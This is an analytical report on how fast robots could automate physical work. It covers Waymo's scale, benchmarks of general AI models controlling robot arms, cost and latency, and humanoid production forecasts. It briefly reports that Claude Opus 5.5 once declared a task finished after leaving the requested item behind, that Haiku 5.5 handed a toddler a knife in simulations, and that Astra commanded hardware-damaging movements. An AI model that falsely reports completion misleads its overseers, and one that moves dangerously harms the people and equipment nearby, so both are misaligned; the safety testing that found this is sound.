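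The results also do not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's early driverless cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed much more often. Regulators had allowed both companies to operate there.

### A tiny share of all driving

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025 and added at least 129 million in the first ten months of 2026. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, which makes Waymo's share about 0.005%, or one mile in 21,000. In California, where it is most active, the share was about 0.04% in the third quarter, or one mile in 2,400. Counting only miles with a passenger on board roughly halves that.

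Most driving is unpaid, so Waymo's share of driving differs from its share of paid work. If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars does the work of three full-time drivers, the fleet replaces 12,000 of about 160 million US workers. That adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the deployed automation share.

Waymo's growth rate depends on whether it is measured in miles or rides. Its California mileage nearly doubled in a year, but rides in September were up only 50%. Between the second and third quarters, mileage rose 18% while rides fell 3%, because the cars spent more time empty. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas. Waymo would reach 1% of California's driving in about four and a half years if its mileage kept doubling every year, or in nearly eight years if mileage grew 50% a year.

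Waymo plans to grow faster than either rate, to 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to Collins (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Investors and lenders are funding this growth, since the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter.

### What carries over to other robots

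Most robots will need far less evidence than 270 million miles of driving. A laundry can tolerate a robot that fails on 1% of towels and can measure that rate within days, but no regulator would allow a taxi that crashed on 1% of its trips.

In other ways driving is the easier problem. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, and its software controls little more than steering and speed, on roads where everyone follows the same rules. Carmakers had already built reliable vehicles, and people drive billions of miles in cars that can record what they do, whereas robot makers still lack durable robot hands and comparable data. The 13 years between DARPA's urban race and the first public service are a poor guide to how long other robots will take. Showing that a towel-folding robot works reliably takes much less time, but a robot that can tidy any home may take longer to develop.

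The need for human support probably carries over better. Six years after opening to the public, Waymo still has people helping its cars remotely and still enters new cities with small fleets. Robots that do varied tasks will probably need both remote help and small initial fleets, especially since brief advice may not be enough to get a stuck robot working again. A remote worker can tell a car which lane to use, but may have to take control of a robot's arms to free a tangled sheet.

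Driving is the closest precedent for robots that could seriously hurt someone, such as one that lifts patients out of bed. Suppose human carers seriously injure a patient once in every 100,000 lifts. By the same rule, a robot would need about 300,000 lifts without a serious injury to show it is no worse. A hundred robots each doing 50 lifts a day could do that many in two months, but a hospital would first need a reason to trust them with patients.

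## General-purpose AI models as robot controllers

Driverless cars and warehouse robots run on software that engineers wrote or trained for the job. In September 2026, researchers found that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could also control robot arms. OpenAI had announced the model on 3 September with videos of software tasks such as 3D modelling. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap arm and some paintbrushes the following week, and that within five iterations it produced a very good copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

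Tests on standard robot tasks followed within weeks. If general models get better at handling objects as their other abilities improve, manual work could be automated before robotics companies close the data gap.

### How a text model moves an arm

Until 2026, robots mostly used language models for planning. According to Understanding AI, Google's PaLM-E, announced in March 2023, could write a command such as "move the blue block to the left", but other software had to carry it out. Google then built RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), which generated the robot's movements directly. Early in 2026, Epoch AI still expected general models to be used to determine what needed to be done and track the steps. Figure already used OpenAI's models this way in its robots.

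In direct control, the general model chooses the movements too. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, describe one such system in full, using a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper. Each turn has four steps:

1. The model receives the task in words, two small camera images, and 12 numbers that describe the gripper's position, orientation and opening.
2. It writes out target numbers for the gripper, such as a position in metres and whether to open or close, with a short note explaining the move.
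3. Ordinary software divides the path to the target into small steps, and the arm carries out 20 of them a second.
4. New images and numbers go back to the model.

The model gets at most 80 turns, each of which moves the arm for just over half a second on average. It has a written record of the whole attempt but only the two most recent sets of images. It receives no training or examples for the task, so the test is zero-shot.

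A vision-language-action model (VLA) can react within a fraction of a second, but it usually needs recordings of a new task to do that task well. A general-purpose model can attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it.

Even when a model controls a robot directly, conventional software still calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to its target. In tests for *Embo-Harness* (2026), models that had to set the joint angles themselves succeeded in only 20% of attempts. They also specified similar movements whether the robot had a short or a long time to make them, which suggests that they account poorly for the time available.

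### Astra against models built for robots

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares Astra with purpose-built robot models on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks. It reports that Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 simulated attempts, ahead of all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.3%, though its strengths are very different from Astra's. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a success rate of 0.9%.

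| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

DM0.5 wins three of the five categories, and without the Open category it would lead overall by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra generalises far better but is far worse at precise work. Precision would matter more for a factory with one fixed job, while a household robot needs both abilities.

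*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with the VLA π0.5 on matched tasks from five other sets, without training either on the tasks. Astra did better on every set and completed every task that π0.5 completed. The comparison is fair for a robot facing an unfamiliar task, but it is weak evidence of how the two would compare on a fixed job, because a company would normally train π0.5 on that job first.

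Espinola and colleagues tested six general models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks with several steps each. Astra did best, completing 44% of its attempts at the highest reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 43%. Success varied by task. Across all models and settings, 58% of attempts to put cream cheese and butter in a basket succeeded, but only one in 180 attempts to put a mug in a microwave and close the door did. No model completed the task of putting two mugs on the correct plates or the task of putting a mug on a plate with a pudding to its right.

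The robot caused some of these failures. On average, the arm moved only 64% to 72% of the commanded distance, so a 10 cm command moved it about 7 cm and the model had to correct the difference. Many models detected this shortfall during an attempt and recorded it, but the test didn't pass their notes on to the next attempt.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that lets models learn. Each model controls a simulated humanoid, practises every task five times, then makes ten scored attempts using its saved notes and code. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The robot's body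 was the same throughout, so the easy tasks show that the models could walk it around and use its hands. They could not reliably handle loose or awkward objects.

### Mistakes and recoveries

Success rates don't show where attempts go wrong, so Du and colleagues examined individual movements. They used attempts from 12 benchmarks, most of them simulated, in which Astra had written down the purpose of each movement, such as closing the gripper around a purple block. A second instance of Astra then judged from the camera images whether each movement had achieved its purpose.

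About half of the successful attempts (49.8%) included at least one failed action. Astra recovered from 57.7% of its 12,163 failed actions, for example by reopening the gripper, shifting it and trying again. Robots that learn only by copying people tend to be worse at recovering, because a mistake puts them in a position the demonstrations never covered. The Siemens team staged recoveries for π0.5 to learn from.

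Mistakes still made success much less likely. Attempts succeeded 75% of the time with no failed actions, 40% with one or two, and 13% with more. Overall, only about 22% of attempts with at least one failed action succeeded.

| What went wrong | Share of failed actions | Share later recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or dropped the object | 53.6% | 63.7% |
| Collision or unintended movement | 22.3% | 59.1% |
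| Object or contact out of line with its target | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| Movement left incomplete | 5.8% | 68.2% |
| Tool had no effect | 2.4% | 29.6% |
| Wrong object, order or category | 0.2% | 85.7% |

Three in five of the grasping failures happened as the gripper closed. The model had usually reached the right object but narrowly missed the grasp, often because the gripper was slightly too high or too far to one side. It recovered least often when the grasp had to be accurate to within a few millimetres, and more attempts hardly helped.

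The 0.2% figure counts only actions that contradict the model's own stated purpose. If the model chooses the wrong can and picks it up, the action counts as a success. On LIBERO-10, Claude Opus 5.5 once put tomato sauce and ketchup in the basket, left the requested alphabet soup on the table and declared the task finished. The figure therefore shows that Astra almost always acts on the object it has chosen, but doesn't measure how often that object is the right one.

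RoboDojo accounted for 82% of the failed actions, so these percentages mostly describe one benchmark. Astra judged its own work, but this is less of a problem than it sounds because it accepted 7% of 264 actions that people had labelled as failures, while other leading models accepted 27% to 31%.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, compared ten models on planning and manipulation in their Embodied Agent Arena. In the planning tasks, a model combines ready-made operations into household, navigation or scientific procedures. In the manipulation tasks, it also has to control an arm and gripper well enough to move the objects to the right places.

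| Model | Planning (157 tasks) | Manipulation (182 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 36.9% | 9.3% |

The planning and manipulation sets contain different tasks, so Astra's 38-point drop doesn't mean that it failed to carry out tasks it had planned correctly. But the order of the models also changes, and Opus 5.5 leads in manipulation despite being far behind Astra in planning. Its lead over Astra is only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, so it could be luck, but the gap in planning is much too large to be.

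Understanding a scene also isn't enough to control a robot well. Qwen-Max correctly answered 68.9% of the Arena's questions about spatial relations, close to Astra's 69.4%, but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks as Astra.

### Rapid progress on real arms

Simulations leave out many of the faults of real robots, such as sagging arms and slightly misplaced cameras. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested nine general-purpose models on the same physical two-armed robot. The models attempted six RoboDojo tasks, including stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting three objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task and up to 40 actions per attempt.

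Leet and colleagues gave partial credit, which overstates how much work the robot finished. Putting two objects in the safe, for instance, scored 50%. Among models released from July to October 2026, the best average score doubled every 54 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 0.13 percentage points above Opus 5.5, but at 48.4% it can double only once more.

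The stronger models aimed better and were also better at telling whether they were holding a bowl. The bowls had walls so thin that the gripper's position sensor gave the same reading whether the gripper had pinched a bowl or closed on nothing. Stronger models tested the grip by lifting the bowl, while weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding. One would expect general reasoning to help a robot with this kind of problem. It didn't help with two bottles near the limit of the arm's reach. The models stood one upright in six of 180 attempts and never managed both.

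The robotics company XDOF found similar progress on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. With 480 attempts per model, the improvement is far too large to be chance. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, a task no model had completed in 143 earlier attempts.

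Harder tasks on real robots remain mostly unsolved. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts the best general model's success rate at one in ten on the hardest tasks in a physical version of RoboDojo. Astra succeeded in only 7 of 100 attempts at the real desk tasks in Du and colleagues' analysis.

### Whether general progress is the cause

The title of Leet and colleagues' paper refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on people's knowledge of a particular problem. If the lesson applies to robots, companies that build specialized robot models may be overtaken by companies that build better general-purpose ones.

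Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, has the most useful data on how well general-purpose models control robots. It combines results from many benchmarks into one rating, and a model rated 400 points above another has 10-to-1 odds of outscoring it. Across 21 language models, those with higher scores on coding tests tended to have higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This supports the bitter lesson, since models that are better at programming are usually better at controlling robots too.

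The newest leading models are exceptions, with higher robot-control ratings than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points above the prediction, or about nine times the odds, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points above, or about three times the odds. Tests of general intelligence don't explain the difference either. Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than its predecessor, but its robot-control rating is only 70 points higher.

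Playground suggests that some AI developers have begun training their models specifically for robots, though its results can't prove it. If so, the fastest recent gains are poor evidence that general progress alone produces robot skill. They would show that a strong general model is a good starting point for robot training, which is also the idea behind VLAs. Progress could still be very fast, because a large AI developer can spend far more on such training than most robotics companies, but it would depend on that spending and on having suitable tasks for the models to practise.

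Simulation offers some room for such practice. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) tested three leading models, which failed all of its realistic test tasks. But at least one of them completed 44% of an easier set, and they earned partial credit on most of the rest. Tasks that a model sometimes completes are the most useful for learning by trial and error. But the simulation-to-reality gap would limit this practice too.

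### Half a minute to decide

Du and colleagues measured how long each model took between receiving an observation and starting the next movement. The median was 0.11 seconds for π0.5 and 31.9 seconds for Astra, about 290 times as long. A half-minute delay is tolerable when the robot is handling a bowl that sits on a table. But a glass that slips from a gripper a metre above the floor lands in less than half a second, so a model that needs even one second per decision can't catch it or tighten the grip in time.

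A robot controlled directly by a general-purpose AI model would spend most of its day waiting for the model to respond. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) shows one hour in which a robot under Astra's direct control moved for only 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Waiting can also damage the robot. In Leet and colleagues' tests, Argon sometimes took so long to respond that an arm overheated while holding itself up.

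Faster service is available, but it is expensive. Multiplying the speeds and prices that Leet and colleagues report gives the cost of running each model for an hour:

| Model and setting | Steps completed per hour | Cost per step | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fastest service | 54.4 | $4.51 | $245 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 35.5 | $1.22 | $43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | $0.97 | $7 |
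| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.4 | $0.38 | $5 |

A step here is a stage of a task, such as placing one object in the safe. If a person who costs $30 an hour takes five seconds for a step, it costs about 4 cents. Excluding the cost of the robot, the cheapest model costs nine times as much as the person and takes 50 times as long, and the fastest model costs more than 100 times as much as the person. On LIBERO-10, Astra cost about $7 per attempt and $16 per success, while GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded less often but cost only $5 per success.

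Between July and September, the lowest cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38 and the highest speed rose more than fourfold, although different models set the two records. Anthropic also sells a version of Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, according to Mowshowitz. Delay is probably a harder problem than cost, because a model that reasons in words before every movement can hardly react as fast as a small network that produces movements directly.

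### Contact without touch

Better vision and reasoning won't fix every error. In the simulated tests of *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), about 80% of leading models' failures came after the robot had made contact with the object. In one attempt, a lid ended up 6 mm off centre, three times the permitted error, but looked almost the same on camera as a lid placed correctly. In another task, a person would have felt the button reach the end of its travel, but three of four models kept pushing with a force of 70 to 138 newtons, roughly the weight of 7 to 14 kg.

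The lack of touch is a smaller handicap than these examples suggest, at least in simple tasks. Du and colleagues tested Astra on two benchmarks designed for robots with touch sensors, and it completed 76% and 80% of its attempts using cameras alone. Most of its failed actions there were alignment errors. General models can also take touch readings if the robot has the sensors, and *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) has begun to test how well Astra interprets them. But the model would still receive these readings only once per decision, which is too late to stop a slip.

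Safety is a separate obstacle. Leet and colleagues report that the team that first tested Astra on RoboDojo also tried it on real arms, but stopped after 33 recorded attempts because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. Leet and colleagues' own system limits how far an arm can move in one action.

A limit on distance can't prevent a movement that looks harmless but has a bad result. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written questions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, but that rate is still high enough to matter.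 They attribute much of the difference between the written and robot results to models misunderstanding their surroundings. A company therefore can't rely on a model's good record in conversation when deciding whether to let it move things near people.

### Code, training data and supervision

A general model can avoid most of the delay and cost by doing its work before the robot starts, for example by writing a program that the robot runs on its own. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a test in which programs developed with Opus 5.5 controlled a real two-armed robot through eight tasks. The programs succeeded in 92% of trials without the model's involvement. Rerunning such a program costs almost nothing, so the cost of writing it matters little in a job that repeats thousands of times.

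Robot-control programs written by AI models can also match those written by human experts. The Decoder reports that a coding agent given only basic functions equalled or beat human-written robot code on four of seven tasks. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in August 2025, Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics got more done with a robot dog, and did it faster, when they had Claude's help.

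How well a model controls a robot depends partly on how much freedom it has. In Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026), Astra controlled a real robot directly on a test of picking out objects and succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the test. However, Leet and colleagues report that in Berman, Ilie and colleagues' *Claude plays robotics* (2026), models did better when they wrote code or directed trained controllers than when they issued low-level commands. Ready-made movements seem to help only if they suit the objects being handled.

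General models can also produce training data for faster ones. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, a general model wrote programs that solved simulated tasks using the exact positions of all the objects. Recordings of these programs running served as demonstrations for π0.5, which had to learn the same tasks from camera images alone, as it would on a real robot. This method could make demonstrations much cheaper because no person has to steer the robot, but they are only as realistic as the simulator.

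A third option is for the general model to supervise while a VLA controls the robot's movements. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot had Astra correct the target and bring the gripper into position before the VLA, π0.5, took over. Together they completed 48% of selected RoboDojo tasks. They used 45% fewer tokens than Astra alone, but still about 12 million per attempt. In the one-hour comparison from *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, a similar arrangement raised the share of time the robot spent moving from 4.4% to 15.2%.

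AI supervision could also replace some of the people who now help robots remotely in laundries and warehouses. At $30 an hour, two minutes of a person's help costs $1, whereas each of Toropov's attempts with Astra cost about $5. Monitoring a robot for failures costs much less than correcting them. Du and colleagues trained a small open model to judge robot actions for about 0.2 cents each, though it accepted 13% of the actions that people had judged to be failures. Nearly a tenth of Astra's grasping failures were movements made with an already empty gripper, which a monitor might notice.

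## How fast robots could spread

If a developer trained a model that could do most manual work through a robot, it could send copies to suitable robots all over the world within days, but manufacturers would still have to build the robots. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022, whereas factories have about 5 million industrial robots after more than 60 years of buying them.

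### Industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, collects sales figures from robot makers. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the number in use rose 9% to 5 million. That is more than double the number seven years earlier, an average growth rate of a little over 10% a year. Because the number in use rose by only about 410,000 in 2025, factories must also have retired roughly 190,000 robots, so nearly a third of the new robots were replacements.

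| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |
| World | Over 600,000 | +11% |

Nearly all of the growth was in China. Factories in the rest of the world installed just under 250,000 robots in each of the two years. China's factories already had around 2 million working robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

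Factories still have far fewer robots than people. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) gives 2024 figures of 267 robots per 10,000 factory employees in Western Europe, 204 in North America (one for every 49 employees) and 131 in Asia. Countries differ much more than continents do. In 2023, South Korea had 1,012 and the United States had 295, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR).

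The federation expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7% a year, installations would double in ten years. Sales of robots that work outside factories are growing faster. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods.

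### Humanoids

Counts of humanoid robots vary with the definition. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the federation's first count, about 7,000 sold in 2025. That count excludes consumer and military models and, according to LiveNews.co.nz, robots under 140 cm tall. Market research firms counted more. Omdia counted over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026); Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*); and IDC counted about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026).

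Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them from July to September, according to Counterpoint's count, the latest available, in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Another quarter at that rate would bring the year's total to about 54,000. Bank of America's estimate of 90,000 for the year, which Reuters reported in September, now looks far too high, because makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last three months to reach it. China accounted for 77.9% of shipments in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

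Most of these robots don't replace workers. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and recording training data, while 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. If those shares hold all year, factories and warehouses will receive about 10,000 humanoids. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers' pilots usually involve fewer than ten robots.

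The rapid growth in humanoid robot production may not last. Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, that production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, but they consider that trend anomalous because so few buyers wanted the robots for productive work. Growth may already be slowing. Shipments from July to September were 45% above the quarterly average for the first half of the year, which corresponds to doubling about every eight months.

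### From 54,000 a year to 100 million

If makers build P robots in the first year and multiply their output by g every year, the total they have built after n years is

N = P × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

With 54,000 robots in 2026 as the first year, the time needed to build 100 million depends mostly on g.

| Growth in yearly output | Years to a total of 100 million | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 7.5 | 2033 |
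| Doubling | 10.9 | 2036 |
| 50% | 16.9 | 2042 |
| 24%, as for professional service robots in 2025 | 28 | 2054 |
| 11%, as for industrial robots in 2025 | 51 | About 2077 |

The starting figure matters much less. If output doubles every year, counting only the 10,000 or so humanoids bound for factories and warehouses would add about two and a half years to the timeline.

Wear also matters less when output grows quickly. If output doubles every year, 97% of all robots ever built are less than five years old, so few have worn out. If output grows 11% a year, the share is about 41%, and much of production goes to replacing old machines.

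A total of 100 million robots would greatly change manual work without taking it over. Running 6,000 hours a year at a quarter of human speed, they would do the work of about 75 million full-time employees. At human speed they would do the work of 300 million, compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

### How cost falls with volume

Manufacturers usually find ways to make a product more cheaply as they build more of it. A common rule of thumb, Wright's law, says that every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of a unit by the same proportion:

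C = C₀ × (1 − L)ᵈ

Here C₀ is the starting cost, L is the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling, and d is the number of doublings. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a set of rough estimates of robot economics, Todd uses 20% for L, the figure for solar energy. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, would then cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $10,700.

Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from a 5% to a 40% cost reduction per doubling. After ten doublings, the robot would cost about $60,000 at the 5% rate and about $600 at the 40% rate. Todd also argues that a humanoid might eventually cost $1,000 because it contains only about a tenth as much material as a car, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement remain difficult to make. This second argument is weaker because much of the cost of a robot joint comes from making it precisely.

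Humanoid prices already average well below $100,000. IDC's figures of about 18,000 humanoids and $440 million in revenue for 2025 imply roughly $24,000 each, though many of them were small, and Unitree's child-sized G1 sells for around $13,500. Four-legged robots offer some evidence that prices fall as volume rises. Makers built about 81,000 of them in 2025, and Denain and Rivière report that Chinese companies have undercut Boston Dynamics by over 90%, with entry-level models at about $1,600. The cheaper models probably do less, so the price gap probably overstates how far costs have fallen.

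Wright's law also applies poorly to parts that other industries already buy in huge numbers. Suppose a $30,000 robot contains $10,000 of cameras, batteries and wiring that get no cheaper, and the cost of everything else falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. After ten doublings, the robot would cost about $12,100, compared with $3,200 if all its parts got cheaper at that rate. Fitting a robot into a workplace, which can cost as much as the machine, gets cheaper only if each installation resembles the previous ones.

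### Parts and factories

Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids a year the world's current output of each part could supply if every other buyer went without.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution position encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
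| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. It turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, so a small motor can lift a heavy arm. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the calculation needs six, which gives the limit of 500,000 humanoids a year. If production doubled every year from 54,000, it would reach that limit in a little over three years.

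The limit will rise as suppliers expand. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand surged, because reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip making. But Denain and Rivière assumed a simple robot without dexterous hands. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, the motorised units that move joints, for each hand. If other makers copied that design, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Robots need better hands for much manual work, but adding them would slow production.

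Batteries are a much smaller problem. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of them a year, and 100 million humanoids with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would take a tenth of that.

The rare-earth magnets in their motors could be harder to get. The world makes roughly 250,000 tonnes of the strongest kind a year, about nine tenths of it in China. If a humanoid needs 3 kg, making a million robots a year would take about 1% of that output, and making 100 million a year would take more than the world now produces. Politics can interrupt the supply long before demand gets that high. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets were affecting production of Tesla's humanoid.

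Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited funding, building a robot factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. They calculate that building 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Their floor-space estimate assumes that Agility Robotics' factory in the United States will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. The factory now builds 150 to 500 a year, but the assumption is reasonable for a mature factory because car plants achieve a similar production density.

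### The case for a fast build-up

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, call the fastest version of this growth an "industrial explosion", in which machines build the factories that build more machines. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and automated factories reproduce themselves without human labour. The third depends on manufacturing with atomic precision.

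The first phase needs no new robots. An AI model could watch through a worker's camera and explain how to wire a machine or pour a foundation, so that people with little training could help build factories. This would not directly raise the deployed automation share, but it would ease the shortage of skilled workers that slows construction. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week, but such growth seems to depend on the later phases, with which there is little practical experience.

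*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a more cautious calculation from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything in more machines, physical output could double roughly every year. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. The build-up would begin slowly because few of the necessary machines exist, but Binder expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years. Investors would have a strong motive to fund this, since a $30,000 robot that matched a $30-an-hour worker and ran day and night would pay for itself in six weeks.

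Todd suggests that robot production could grow faster if car factories were converted to make robots, much as the car industry switched to building tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total weight of 135 million tonnes. If half of that capacity, by weight, went into 80-kilogram robots, it could produce about 840 million a year, and Todd thinks the conversion could take under five years. But weight is a poor guide to what a car plant can make. Building a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times the world's present output of planetary reducers, and car plants aren't equipped to make up that shortage.

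Wartime figures are more modest. Denain and Rivière compared growth before and after sudden increases in demand. US fighter production had been growing 25% a year, then nearly tripled each year during the war. Annual growth in Soviet tank production rose from 32% to 91%. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with government money. These governments could also order companies to convert to war production, which no robot maker can do.

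If demand for humanoids jumped at the end of 2027, growth at wartime rates would bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for factories and parts, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The lower figures are better supported, because much of the first year would go into building factories. Denain and Rivière assume people manage the expansion. Capable AI or robots that build robots could speed it up.

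### The case for a slow one

A reader of Todd's estimates objected that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. A car factory depends on several layers of suppliers, and one missing memory chip can stop the line. A humanoid also has many more finely fitted moving parts than an electric car, and each robot needs calibration. The reader expected it to take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. That estimate now looks too pessimistic for simple humanoids, since AgiBot alone had built 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The objection is more convincing for robots with strong, durable hands.

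In 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and he hoped for them by 2040. He also predicted that an affordable robot able to get around almost any American home would arrive no earlier than 2035. The first prediction is still open. Figure's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes suggest that the second date may prove too late, though the trials do not yet amount to an affordable product.

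Safety rules could delay humanoids more than other robots. An arm bolted to the floor becomes fairly safe when someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot falls over and could hit someone nearby. Makers can avoid this by using wheels, which are good enough for most factory floors. The federation lists safety standards among the main limits on humanoids, along with high training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case in industry.

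Driverless taxis show how slowly machines can spread even after they work. Six years after opening to the public, Waymo has 4,000 cars. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* points out that although Waymo's technology works, it will still take years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

Companies also tend to keep equipment that still works. In 2025, factories retired only about 4% of the industrial robots they had at the start of the year. If a company's machines last, say, 12 years and it replaces them only when they wear out, it will have replaced half of them after six. A cheap enough robot would be worth buying sooner, but a company that has to move walls or retrain staff to use it will often wait.

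### Whether AI that can do office work can run robots

The fast case depends on Binder's explicit assumption that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote work includes controlling machines in real time, so this is true almost by definition. But AI could take over most office work long before it can do all of it, so a company could automate its accounts while still employing people in its stockroom. GPT-6 Astra is far better at analysing a spreadsheet than at moving a robot arm, for which it needs about half a minute per decision.

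The assumption also requires adequate robot bodies. Binder argues that machines under good control can already do skilled work, because remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and have performed surgery. Tests with remote operators gave mixed results. In Arkhangelskiy's trials, the operator performed far better with the arm than the AI models did, but at Siemens the operators couldn't handle the bag as they would have by hand.

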